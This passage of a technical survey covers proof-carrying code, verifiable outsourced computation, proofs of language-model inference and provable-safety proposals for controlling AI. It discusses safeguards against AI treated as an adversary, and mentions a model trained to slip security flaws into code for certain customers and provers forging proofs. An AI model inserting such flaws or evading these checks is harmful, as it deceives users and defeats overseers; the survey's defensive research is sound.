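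### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter looks at each packet arriving from the network and decides whether to pass it to a particular application. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in machine-level code for the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also forbade backward jumps, so that every filter would finish.

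| Filter accepts | Instructions | Program and proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP (address lookup) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets (used for web pages and e-mail) sent to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The theorem prover, described in the paper as a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without human help, thousands of times as long as the host took to check one. When the prover got stuck, the programmer had to give it another fact about arithmetic.

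They then timed the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and compared them with three alternatives. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), the standard system at the time, interpreted each filter instruction by instruction and was about ten times slower. Filters written in a safe subset of the programming language Modula-3 took about twice as long. The filters with proofs also ran about 25 percent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, in which a tool inserts checks before memory operations.

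The comparison with software fault isolation best shows the value of proofs, because both versions started from the same hand-written code. Much of the tenfold gap with BPF comes from running machine code directly instead of interpreting it. Even the 25 percent gap with fault isolation is not an exact comparison, because the fault-isolated filters could read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory, including any part beyond the end of the packet.

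Checking a proof takes time at the start, so the method saves time overall only if the filter runs often enough. The TCP filter made up the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this would have taken about a second and half a minute, respectively.

### What the host still has to trust

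The proof checker is small, but the host also relies on the verification-condition generator. If the generator leaves out a requirement, the producer can prove the wrong formula and the checker will accept the proof. The host relies on the proof rules as well, since a false rule can make a false formula provable.

The parts that a host had to trust grew as the systems became more ambitious. SpecialJ, built by the company Cedilla Systems, compiled Java programs to machine code with proofs. Java was then the most common language for programs that browsers downloaded and ran. In *JVM TCB*, Appel and Wang (2002) counted the code that a host had to trust in several Java systems. Mistakes in SpecialJ's compiler and theorem prover, 42,000 lines together, could not endanger the host. But the host had to trust about 34,600 other lines, made up of 23,000 lines of generator, 700 lines of logical rules,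 1,400 lines of proof checker, and the code that manages memory and supports running programs. The conventional Java systems they measured required trust in between 47,800 and 229,100 lines.

Appel (2001) responded by removing the generator. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* starts from general mathematical logic, a few axioms of arithmetic and a definition of what each machine instruction does. For example, an add instruction might set register 1 to the sum of registers 2 and 3 and leave every other register and all of memory unchanged. A load from memory has a next state only if the policy allows the program to read that address. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

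The producer then has to prove everything else, including the facts about types and instructions that were built into Necula's rules and generator. A host using this system trusts the logic, the description of the processor, the policy and the checker. The policy treats any instruction missing from the description as illegal, so an omission may make the producer's work harder but doesn't endanger the host.

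Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built such a checker for the Sparc processor with fewer than 2,700 trusted lines of code. They compare this with 36,000 for SpecialJ, but that figure includes code for managing memory and supporting running programs. SpecialJ's comparable parts, its generator, rules and checker, come to about 25,000 lines, roughly nine times as many. The policies also differ. SpecialJ enforced Java's type rules, while the Sparc checker's policy covered illegal instructions and the range of memory a program may use.

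Of the 2,700 lines, 1,865 state the theorem the producer has to prove, and 1,465 of these describe the Sparc. The proof checker takes up only about 800. A producer may define whatever it likes inside its own proof, because the checker examines each step. But the host has to trust every definition in the theorem itself, because if one is wrong, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

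Appel and colleagues cite a study of early Java browsers that found about one security bug per 3,000 lines of code. At that rate, SpecialJ's generator would have had seven or eight bugs, and the whole foundational system about one. The rate for early browsers may not apply to code written by proof specialists, but the comparison explains why Appel and colleagues cared about the line count.

A smaller trusted base means more work for the producer. In a later textbook chapter, Necula accepts that his own architecture is somewhat less trustworthy than the foundational one, but argues that it requires less of producers and can handle even very large programs. *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators* (Necula and Schneck, 2003) presents a compromise in which the producer supplies most of the verifier and the host must trust only a small part of it.

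### The false rule in SpecialJ

SpecialJ needed about 150 proof rules to describe Java's types, and at least one was false. League (2002) reported in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* that the faulty rule was a major security hole that had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

The flaw concerned how Java programs call methods, the procedures that belong to an object. Each object holds a pointer to a table of its methods. To run the method `toString` on an object $x$, the compiled program looks up the method in $x$'s table and passes it $x$. The program must pass $x$ itself, because the method is written for data laid out as it is in $x$. SpecialJ's types described objects and methods by their declared class, so if $x$ and $y$ both had the declared class `Object`, the rules allowed a program to look up the method in $x$'s table and pass it $y$.

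In League's example, $x$ holds the address of an array of bytes, and its `toString` method writes the number 42 into the array. The object $y$ holds an integer in the same position. When the method runs on $y$, it treats the integer as an address and writes 42 near it. By choosing the integer, an attacker can choose which part of memory to overwrite.

The proof checker could work perfectly and still accept this program, because each step of the proof followed the published rules. More tests of the checker would not have found the problem. The foundational approach would have blocked the program, because the producer would have had to prove the rule, which was impossible.

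In *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues cite the SpecialJ bug as evidence that such rules are hard to get right. They kept the generator but used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove it sound. Their theorem requires the rules to be sound, meaning that if the rules can prove the formula for a program, the program must be safe. The designer of each new system still has to show that its rules meet this condition. In *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, Gladshtein and Leino address the soundness of the generators in present-day program verifiers.

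### The host runs what it accepts

If the host accepts a false proof that a program is safe, the kernel runs the attacker's code with access to all of memory. Even a valid proof guarantees only that the program follows the host's safety policy.

A program whose only instruction jumps back to itself is safe under Appel's definition, because every state it reaches has a next state, and a producer can prove this. A kernel that ran the program would never get control back unless something interrupted it. Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy prevents such loops by forbidding backward jumps, but it lets a filter read any packet and accept or reject it for any reason. A user could therefore install a filter that picks out other people's e-mail, with a valid proof of safety. The kernel would have to prevent this in some other way, such as by restricting who may install filters.

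A host can also set stricter requirements. Necula and Lee describe a version of the kernel table in which the tag is a lock. The program must acquire the lock before it changes the data word and release it before it returns. The host can express the second requirement as a postcondition, a formula that must be true when the program ends. Similar conditions could limit how much memory or time a program uses. Each added condition gives the producer more to prove and the host more definitions to get right, and whoever writes the policy must anticipate the danger. The same applies to later proposals in which an AI system writes both the program and its proof.

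### Linux checks programs without proofs

The Linux kernel now runs user-supplied programs on a very large scale through eBPF, a system that grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter. Engineers use it to filter traffic, monitor performance and detect intrusions. An eBPF program normally arrives without a proof, so a verifier inside the kernel tries to establish that the program is safe. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each register can hold. If it can't establish that a memory access stays within bounds, it rejects the program.

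The host thus does the work that proof-carrying code leaves to the producer. The verifier's main source file has grown to more than 20,000 lines, about as many as SpecialJ's generator, and all of them are in the trusted computing base.

Errors in this code have repeatedly let attackers into the kernel. Two flaws, CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2021-3490, were mistakes in how the verifier worked out the ranges of 32-bit values. For example, if the verifier calculates that a register must hold 0 when it actually holds 1, a program can multiply the register by 4,096 and add the result to an address. The verifier treats the address as unchanged, but the program reads or writes 4,096 bytes away. In a third flaw, CVE-2023-2163, the verifier skipped paths that it wrongly treated as equivalent to ones it had already checked. All three flaws could give an attacker's program unauthorized access to kernel memory.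 Many Linux distributions now prevent ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default, so they no longer rely on the verifier alone to stop a hostile author.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. Suppose a register $x$ holds a number from 0 to 15, and the program computes $y = 15 - x$ and then reads item $x + y$ of a list of 16 items numbered from 0. The sum is always 15, so the read is safe. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each register computes that $x$ and $y$ each lie between 0 and 15 and that their sum could be as high as 30, so it rejects the program.

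*Prove It to the Kernel* (Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, 2025) uses proofs to deal with this problem. When the verifier can't establish a tight enough range, it calls on software outside the kernel instead of rejecting the program. That software looks for a proof of a tighter range, here that $x + (15 - x) = 15$, and sends it back. The kernel checks the proof in time proportional to its length and continues with the new range. With this change, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 real programs that it had previously rejected by mistake.

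The kernel does not need to trust the software that finds these proofs, but it still relies on its own verifier for everything else, including deciding when to request a proof. If the verifier wrongly concludes that a register holds 0, it does not request one. Using proofs this way therefore corrects the verifier's needless rejections but not the mistakes that have let attackers in.

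## How can a client check a computation it did not run?

In proof-carrying code, the host runs a stranger's program on its own machine. A client that rents other people's computers chooses the program but sees only the answer. Running the program again would defeat the purpose, so the client needs evidence about that one run that takes far less work to check than the run would take to repeat.

In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) described how one reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software and untested hardware. One of their examples was the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computation that ran for up to two weeks. They pointed out that repeating a huge computation may not show that its result is correct, because a systematic error in the implementation would appear again.

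### Spot-checking a record of the run

A computer can record every step of a run, but checking the whole record takes about as long as the run itself. Checking a few random steps is quick, but one wrong step in a billion can change the answer, and such a small sample would almost certainly miss it.

Babai and colleagues had the prover rewrite the record in a redundant code, built from low-degree polynomials like those in the sum-check protocol. If the rewritten record passes the random checks with more than a small probability, then a correct record exists. The checker's running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the record's length. Even a record with $10^{80}$ entries has a base-2 logarithm of only about 266. The program's input needs the same kind of encoding, because otherwise the prover could change one digit of the input, do everything else correctly, and escape notice.

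The checker is the only part of the system that anyone has to trust, and the same small checker works for every program. But the prover must not change the record once the questions begin. Babai and colleagues considered a prover that works out each entry on request instead of writing the record down, and saw that it could adapt its answers to earlier questions. They proposed running a second copy of the prover's program separately, asking it one of the same questions, and rejecting if the answers differ. A client on a network can't easily do this because it has no way to keep the two copies apart.

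In 1992 Joe Kilian found another way to keep the prover from changing the record, using a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The prover hashes the entries of the record in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string is left, which it sends to the verifier. When the verifier asks for an entry, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash needed at each round of pairing. The verifier uses these to recompute the final string and checks that it matches the one it received earlier. For a record of about a billion entries, the prover sends 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, with each entry.

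To change an entry afterwards, the prover would need two pieces of data with the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are more possible inputs than 32-byte strings, but for a good hash function, finding one takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, or ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second. An all-powerful prover could find a matching pair and rewrite the record after hearing each question, so Kilian's protocol is an argument and not an interactive proof.

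### Checking a circuit layer by layer

Earlier interactive proofs needed a prover with more than polynomial time, even for easy problems. In a 2008 paper subtitled "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", Goldwasser and colleagues wanted an honest prover that an ordinary server could run. They also wanted soundness against every prover, with no cryptographic assumption.

One protocol treats the computation as a layered circuit. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer below, with the inputs at the bottom and the outputs at the top. The prover makes a claim about the outputs. The protocol reduces this to a claim about one point in the layer below, then does the same for each layer until the claim concerns only the inputs, which the verifier already has.

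Here is a circuit small enough to follow by hand. It takes two numbers and squares each of them twice, so the inputs 2 and 3 become 4 and 9 in the middle layer, then 16 and 81 at the top. We again work modulo 101. For each layer, draw the line that passes through its first value at $X=0$ and its second at $X=1$:

$$V_2(X) = 16 + 65X, \qquad V_1(X) = 4 + 5X, \qquad V_0(X) = 2 + X.$$

The prover claims the outputs 16 and 81. The verifier picks a random number, say 6, and uses the line through the claimed outputs to compute $V_2(6) = 406$, which is 2 modulo 101. If the claimed outputs were wrong, their line would cross the true one in at most one place, so the value computed at a random point would almost certainly be wrong too.

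Each output is the square of a middle value, so $V_2(6)$ is a weighted sum of two squares:

$$V_2(6) = -5\,V_1(0)^2 + 6\,V_1(1)^2.$$

The prover and verifier run sum-check on this sum. The weight is $-5$ at $X=0$ and 6 at $X=1$, so the line through both is $-5+11X$. The prover sends the polynomial $(-5+11X)\,V_1(X)^2$, which is $73X^3+12X^2+77X+21$ modulo 101. Its values at 0 and 1 are 21 and 82, which add up to the required total of 2. The verifier picks another random number, say 10, where the polynomial equals 49. The prover then claims that $V_1(10)=54$. The verifier computes the weight at 10, which is 4, and confirms that $4 \times 54^2$ is 49 modulo 101.

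The verifier still has to check a claim about one point on the middle layer's line, $V_1(10)=54$. The same steps turn it into a claim about the inputs. The next random number is 7, and the prover states that $V_0(7)=9$. The verifier computes $2+7=9$ from the inputs and accepts.

A prover that claimed false outputs would escape detection with probability at most $1/101$ at the first step and $3/101$ at each of the two sum-checks, or about 7 percent in total. Larger fields make this probability negligible, as in ordinary sum-check.

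This verifier did more work than squaring four numbers would have taken. But if the circuit squared each of a million inputs 1,000 times in a row, running it would take a billion multiplications. The verifier would go through the inputs and outputs once each and take part in about 20,000 rounds of sum-check, each with a message of four numbers.

When a gate combines two different values, sum-check ends with claims about two points in the layer below, and an extra step merges them into one claim. The verifier also needs to know which gates feed which, and in a regular circuit a short formula describes this. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can process the circuit once in advance, which takes about as long as running it, but it must not use the results for a second proof.

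The verifier's time grows with the number of layers. If each step of a computation depends on the one before, there are about as many layers as steps, so the method saves the verifier little time. It saves a great deal of time on highly parallel computations, such as multiplying large matrices.

### Replacing the questions with a hash

An interactive protocol requires the verifier to ask questions while it runs. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove this requirement. The prover computes each question itself by hashing the statement together with all its messages so far. The result is a single file that anyone can check later by computing the same hashes. Silvio Micali applied the idea to Kilian's protocol in 1994 to get short written proofs for long computations.

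The method works with protocols in which the prover may see the verifier's random choices, such as sum-check. It can't be applied directly to the graph protocol, because the verifier's coin flip there must stay secret.

In an interactive protocol, the prover has one attempt at each question. When a hash generates the questions instead, the prover can privately try a false message, see which question follows, and start again if that question would expose the falsehood. In the earlier sum-check example, a prover with a false total got through about 2 percent of the time, so it would need about 50 private attempts on average. Even an error probability of $2^{-61}$, which is negligible in an interactive protocol, is too large when the prover can retry privately. A machine making a trillion attempts a second would expect to succeed in about 27 days.

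Designers therefore choose much smaller error probabilities and say how many attempts they allow for. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking the answers of commercial language models, has the verifier sample parts of a computation. If half of the computation is bad, each sample misses the problem with probability 1/2. Forty samples would reduce the chance of missing it to $2^{-40}$ for a single attempt, but the prover may make up to $2^{64}$ attempts, so the design takes 105 samples from each of three groups.

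An all-powerful prover would keep trying until it succeeded, so most protocols of this kind are secure only against provers with a limited number of attempts. A second condition, harder to quantify, is that the security proofs treat the hash as a perfectly random function, an idealisation that cryptographers call the random oracle model. A real hash function is a short public program that anybody can run, and so can the program whose result the prover is proving.

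### Proofs of false statements

The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) discusses an attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov that exploits this gap. The attack targets a standard layer-by-layer protocol that derives its questions from a hash. Their program computes that hash as it runs, so it can determine which question the verifier's check will use.

The squaring example shows why that is fatal. Suppose the program learns that the first question will be 6. The line for the outputs 16 and 82 is $16+66X$, and the line for 2 and 3 is $2+X$. Both equal 8 at $X=6$. The program can therefore output 2 and 3 while its owner claims 16 and 82, and everything after the first question is an honest proof of a true claim. The attack works with any hash function the program can compute. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any program and any desired output, they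 could write a second program that behaves identically and then "prove" that it gave that output.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier found the result exciting as theory but did not expect practical attacks, because it requires highly contrived situations. That is reassuring when the client writes the program. But a hostile prover who writes the program can make it as contrived as it likes, and the client may not notice, since the program behaves correctly when tested.

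Other, more ordinary failures have come from implementation mistakes. A disclosure republished by malware.news describes "Frozen Heart", a class of flaws caused by insecure implementations of the Fiat-Shamir step in several proof systems. The typical mistake is to leave part of the statement out of the hash. In the sum-check example, the prover claimed a false total of 11, and its messages failed at the last step because it needed 14 and the verifier computed 55. Suppose the formula also has a public constant $c$ that the hash does not cover. The prover can then prepare the same messages, see the questions, and only then choose $c = 60$, because $55+60$ is 14 modulo 101. The verifier accepts that the total is 11, when with this constant it is 48. The prover can't choose which false statement the verifier will accept.

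Another mistake is to leave a condition out of a circuit. To show that $y$ is the remainder when $x$ is divided by 10, a circuit may check that $x = 10q + y$ for some whole number $q$. If it doesn't also check that $y$ is less than 10, a prover can claim that the remainder of 27 is 17 and pass the check with $q=1$. In 2024 Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems built on short proofs of this type, and most of those in circuits were missing conditions.

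### What a proof costs

For a long time, creating proofs took too much computation for these ideas to be practical. Pinocchio, a system that Parno, Howell and colleagues published in 2013, was one of the first to come close to practical use. Its proofs were 288 bytes long whatever the computation, and checking one usually took about 10 milliseconds, which was faster than running some programs. Creating a proof was still far slower than running the program. Each program also needed a setup step, and anyone who kept the secret random numbers from that step could forge proofs.

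Later systems avoid the secret and build one circuit for a whole processor, so the client can write an ordinary program. Engineers call these systems zero-knowledge virtual machines, although many of these machines don't provide zero knowledge, meaning that a proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. In May 2025 the company Succinct reported that a cluster of well over a hundred graphics processors could prove more than 90 percent of a sample of blocks from the Ethereum cryptocurrency in under 12 seconds each, the interval between blocks.

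The layer-by-layer method works well for inference, which means running a trained neural network, because most of the work is multiplying matrices. Inference is also a very large computation. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and calculating one token takes billions of multiplications by the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

*DiFR* (2025) lists proving times that ruled out practical use. One general-purpose compiler took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. zkLLM took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion, which *DiFR* extrapolates to 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens. The extrapolation assumes a separate pass for each token. But once a reply exists, a single pass over the whole text recomputes the prediction at every position, so one proof can cover the whole reply.

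*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves computations by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. One graphics processor proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens takes. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents. The proof takes up 134.8 mebibytes, and a client can check it on a single processor core in 19 seconds.

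By that ratio, rerunning the model on the graphics processor would take about two seconds, which is less time than checking the proof. The proof is useful because a client can check it without the expensive hardware or a copy of the weights. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models and auditors.

Other measurements vary widely with the hardware, the model and the method:

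- *zkComposer* (2026) reports that the system zkGPT took 147.7 seconds on a 192-core machine to prove 64 tokens, which the same machine generated in 0.095 seconds. The slowdown is about 1,560 times.
- *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger one, with 16 tokens of text and 32 processor threads.
- *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving costs of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with slowdowns between tens and a thousand times. Its own run of zkLLM took about 1.9 times as long as the figure that zkLLM's authors had published.

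Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Its proofs hide the weights and take up about 18.8 megabytes. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the same text.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, rates proofs of inference as "Requires R&D" because of this overhead, and finds none among the products of the four vendors it examined. Solberg's slowdown of 50, published two months later, is much better than 1,000, but a provider that proved every answer at that rate would still need about 50 times as much hardware.

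Faster methods check less of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals a few of them, which the client checks in 12.44 milliseconds. By comparison, zkLLM needed 388.3 seconds to prove a pass through a model with 7 billion weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), such fast methods rely on the observation that two neural networks with different behavior also have measurably different internal values. This is weaker than a theorem about every prover, because it describes typical models and a dishonest prover has a reason to look for exceptions.

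### Making the arithmetic exact

Small moduli make proofs fast, but the numbers in the computation can be larger than the modulus. Sable works modulo 2,130,706,433. We have already seen a false total of 111 pass as 10 because the two are equal modulo 101, and the same error could occur at many more points in a model's calculations. Solberg therefore has to show, for every operation, that no quantity can exceed the modulus.

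Counting causes a similar problem. Sable handles steps such as rounding by looking up values in a table, and its proof checks that every value looked up is in the table by counting how often each one occurs. The count is taken modulo 2,130,706,433, so if a prover used an illegal value exactly that many times, the count would be 0 and the check would pass. A run over 16,384 tokens involves about 700 billion lookups, which is more than enough for this to happen. Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion and checks each group separately.

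Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change slightly with the order of the additions or the number of requests the server handles together. A proof needs a function with one correct answer, so Solberg replaced the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so a provider who wants to use the proof has to serve that version.

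Song keeps the original arithmetic and checks random samples of it within a tolerance. This weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every response and still pass. Reducing the limit to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The proofs are also still slow. Song reports 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, using a weaker setting, though this design also aims to hide the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion weights, but it reports only one run at that size.

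### Conjectures and machine-checked protocols

Like Kilian's, many current systems have the prover commit to a long table by hashing it. The table is supposed to contain the values of a low-degree polynomial, often at twice as many points as are needed to determine it. The verifier checks random places to test whether the table is close to a genuine one. The number of checks it needs depends on how well a fake table can pass them. With twice as many points as necessary, proven bounds require roughly 200 checks for an error probability of $2^{-100}$. If the strongest conjecture is true, 100 are enough, which makes the proof shorter, and some designers chose their parameters on that assumption.

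In November 2025, Crites and Stewart showed that this strongest conjecture is false. Their counterexamples concern fake tables very close to the theoretical limit, and they proposed a slightly weaker conjecture that the counterexamples do not refute. The refutation does not by itself produce a forged proof, but it removes the justification for parameters that relied on the conjecture. Solberg uses only proven bounds and gets an error of $2^{-103}$, which includes the effect of a puzzle that requires the prover to compute about a billion hashes per attempt. This result still assumes that the hash behaves like a random function.

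Some researchers now write the security argument in a proof assistant such as Lean. Anthropic's researchers proved FlashProve's protocol sound and complete this way, but according to Solberg they tested the programs that implement it rather than proving them correct. Song's design has 28 Lean files with no missing steps, and the paper labels each claim as proved by machine, proved on paper, measured, assumed or still open.

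*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a company blog post by Dalal, describes using an AI model to formalise thirty pages of new, unreviewed arguments about a proof system. Dalal took the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but said that it doesn't replace peer review. A later section covers bugs in proof assistants.

As with proof-carrying code, the client has to trust only the verifier's program, so a client who can formally verify just one program should choose that one.

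### What a proof of inference states

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The client identifies the model by a commitment, a short string computed from its weights. For an open model, anyone can compute this string from the published weights. For a closed model, the client learns only that the provider used the same weights each time, unless someone the client trusts has examined them.

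Song lists several kinds of cheating that such a proof should prevent. A provider may switch to a smaller model when it is busy, round the weights more coarsely than advertised, drop the beginning of a long conversation, or send an old answer to a similar question. A regulator could also use a proof to check that the model a company serves is the one that safety evaluators tested.

Small differences in the statement being proved can affect which kinds of cheating a client detects. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token after a given text. According to Solberg, a provider that cuts a reply short can still get it accepted as a shorter reply. Sable's statement includes the stopping rule and, when the model picks tokens at random, the random seed, so a truncated reply fails verification.

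None of these statements is about whether the answer is right. If a model outputs the claim that water boils at 50 degrees at sea level, a proof can establish that the model produced that output. If training has caused the model to add a security flaw to the code it writes for certain customers, the proof certifies the flawed code as that model's genuine output. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information that the model gets from outside tools, and cases where the model itself does less reasoning than it should.

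The proof also shows nothing about what else the provider's computers do. In Song's words, the statement is "about possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". The provider must have a record of a correct run, but it may have made that record after sending the answer, and it may have run any number of other programs in the meantime.

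## What have AI safety proposals taken from these models?

Tegmark and Omohundro treat every advanced AI as a potential adversary. They think it is worth training models to follow human preferences, but this doesn't protect against someone who retrains an open model to do harm. They want safeguards that work regardless of who runs the AI or what its goals are. Mathematical proof suits this because its validity doesn't depend on who produced it.

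### From proved programs to proved actions

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with proof-carrying code that an AI writes to meet a human specification. AI may help people find gaps in the specification, but it has no part in writing the proof checker. They expect that most deployed programs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. They argue that networks are good at learning, but once a network has learned a method, conventional software can carry it out just as efficiently. Either the network writes that software itself, or a second AI examines the network's internal calculations and translates the method it finds into code.

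In Necula and Lee's scheme, a host that rejects a program protects only itself, since the program's author can still run it elsewhere. To protect everyone else too, Tegmark and Omohundro call for a worldwide standard under which powerful chips run only programs that come with a proof of safety.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes controlling dangerous machines with "provable contracts", secure hardware that lets a device act only after checking that the action obeys a formal rule. A DNA synthesiser, for example, could require a licensed laboratory's digital signature and a proof that the requested sequence is allowed. Further contracts would govern how people change the rules, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

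Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not work without a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past the safeguards on all four.

Developers still have to train the neural networks that discover the methods, and a network in training has no proof of safety. If chips run only proved programs, the training program needs a proof that the untested network inside it can't affect anything outside the program. Proof-carrying code does not solve this confinement problem.

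### What comes from which precedent

The plan for provable AI safety comes mostly from proof-carrying code, including the principle that the host's own rules determine what needs proving. It takes less from outsourced computation, but a provable contract may also accept the short cryptographic proofs developed in that field. The only idea it takes from interactive proofs is soundness against every possible prover. Its proofs are single messages, and the checker uses no randomness and asks no questions. Debate between AI systems, a separate proposal, makes more use of interaction.

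Tegmark and Omohundro go beyond all three precedents by arguing that proof is the only way to be safe. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the assumptions. A computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable AI may find that way.

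The argument is right for a machine that the assumptions describe completely, because one could in principle check all its states. But the proof can be far too long to write down, since a device with only 100 bytes of memory has more than $10^{240}$ states. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that there is a flaw. The argument also doesn't cover the people and equipment around the computer.

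### Adding a model of the world

Necula and Lee's proofs concern which memory addresses a program uses. A proof that a drone will not hit a building also needs facts about air, motors and buildings. The guaranteed safe AI framework, which David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and fourteen others published in 2024, puts these facts in a world model. The world model corresponds to the precondition and processor description in proof-carrying code, the safety specification to the host's policy, and the verifier to the proof checker. The specification may involve probabilities, so the verifier might show that the chance of some accident is below one in a million.

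Suppose an AI writes a program to control the water in a 100-litre tank. According to the world model, the inlet valve adds at most 11 litres a minute and the drain always removes at least 2. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The program checks the level every minute and opens the valve for the next minute only if the level is below 90 litres. The short proof is that the level rises by at most 9 litres in a minute, so it stays below 99.

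If a rag blocks the drain, the level can rise by 11 litres and the tank can overflow, even though the proof about the model is still valid. A kernel can make its precondition true by loading the right address into a register before it starts the program, but assuming that the drain works doesn't ensure that it does.

The British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) built its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, around this framework. In 2024 the programme planned to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, and to use AI to build "gatekeepers", systems that check what other AI systems propose to do in areas such as energy supply.

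### How well can AI write proved programs?

These proposals need AI to do work that has taken people a great deal of labor. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof.

In his talk, Tegmark described what he called a toy example of translating a network into a program. His group trained a neural network to add numbers, and an automated tool extracted the method it had learned as Python code. The group then proved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. The proof applies to the Python code, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run that code instead of the network.

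In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues published a much larger test of "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and whatever the verifier needs to accept the program. The test used commercial models with no special training for the task.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
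| Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in many proof steps, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. The problems also differ between languages, so the table doesn't compare the languages alone. The benchmark is a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. On an older test, in which the Dafny program is already written and the model only adds the hints that the verifier needs, the best score rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

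Success here means that the verifier accepted the program for the given specification. If the specification for "return the larger of two numbers" requires only that the result be at least as large as both, a program that returns 8 for 3 and 5 passes. The specification must also require the result to be one of the two numbers. The benchmark supplies the specifications, so it does not measure how well anyone can write them for a new task.

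Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford avoided part of this problem in *Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (2024). Their tool finds each dangerous operation, such as opening a file, in the code that a model suggests. It then generates the condition that must be true before the operation runs, and the model has to prove it. In a small case study, the tool prevented a common attack in which a file name containing "../" makes a program open files outside its intended folder. As with Necula's verification-condition generator, the user doesn't have to write a specification for each program, but the guarantee covers only the chosen dangers.

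AI has also helped with longer proofs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) cites a project from the same year in which a language model helped develop a substantial proof, in the proof assistant Rocq, that a compiler is correct.

### Proving one action at a time

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to make payments, send messages or book travel. The agent can be any model, and nobody has to prove anything about its reasoning, but it must prove that each action it takes with a tool follows an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

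The contract is a condition $C$ on the state of the relevant records, such as "total spending is at most 2,000 euros". For each tool there is a model $D$, which lists the states that could arise while the tool runs. Leaving aside information hidden from the agent and delays, the agent must prove that if the current state is $s$ and it uses the tool with input $i$, then

$$\text{for every state } s', \quad \text{if } D(i, s, s') \text{ then } C(s').$$

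It must also prove that the model allows at least one such state. Otherwise an action that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because any claim about every member of an empty list is true.

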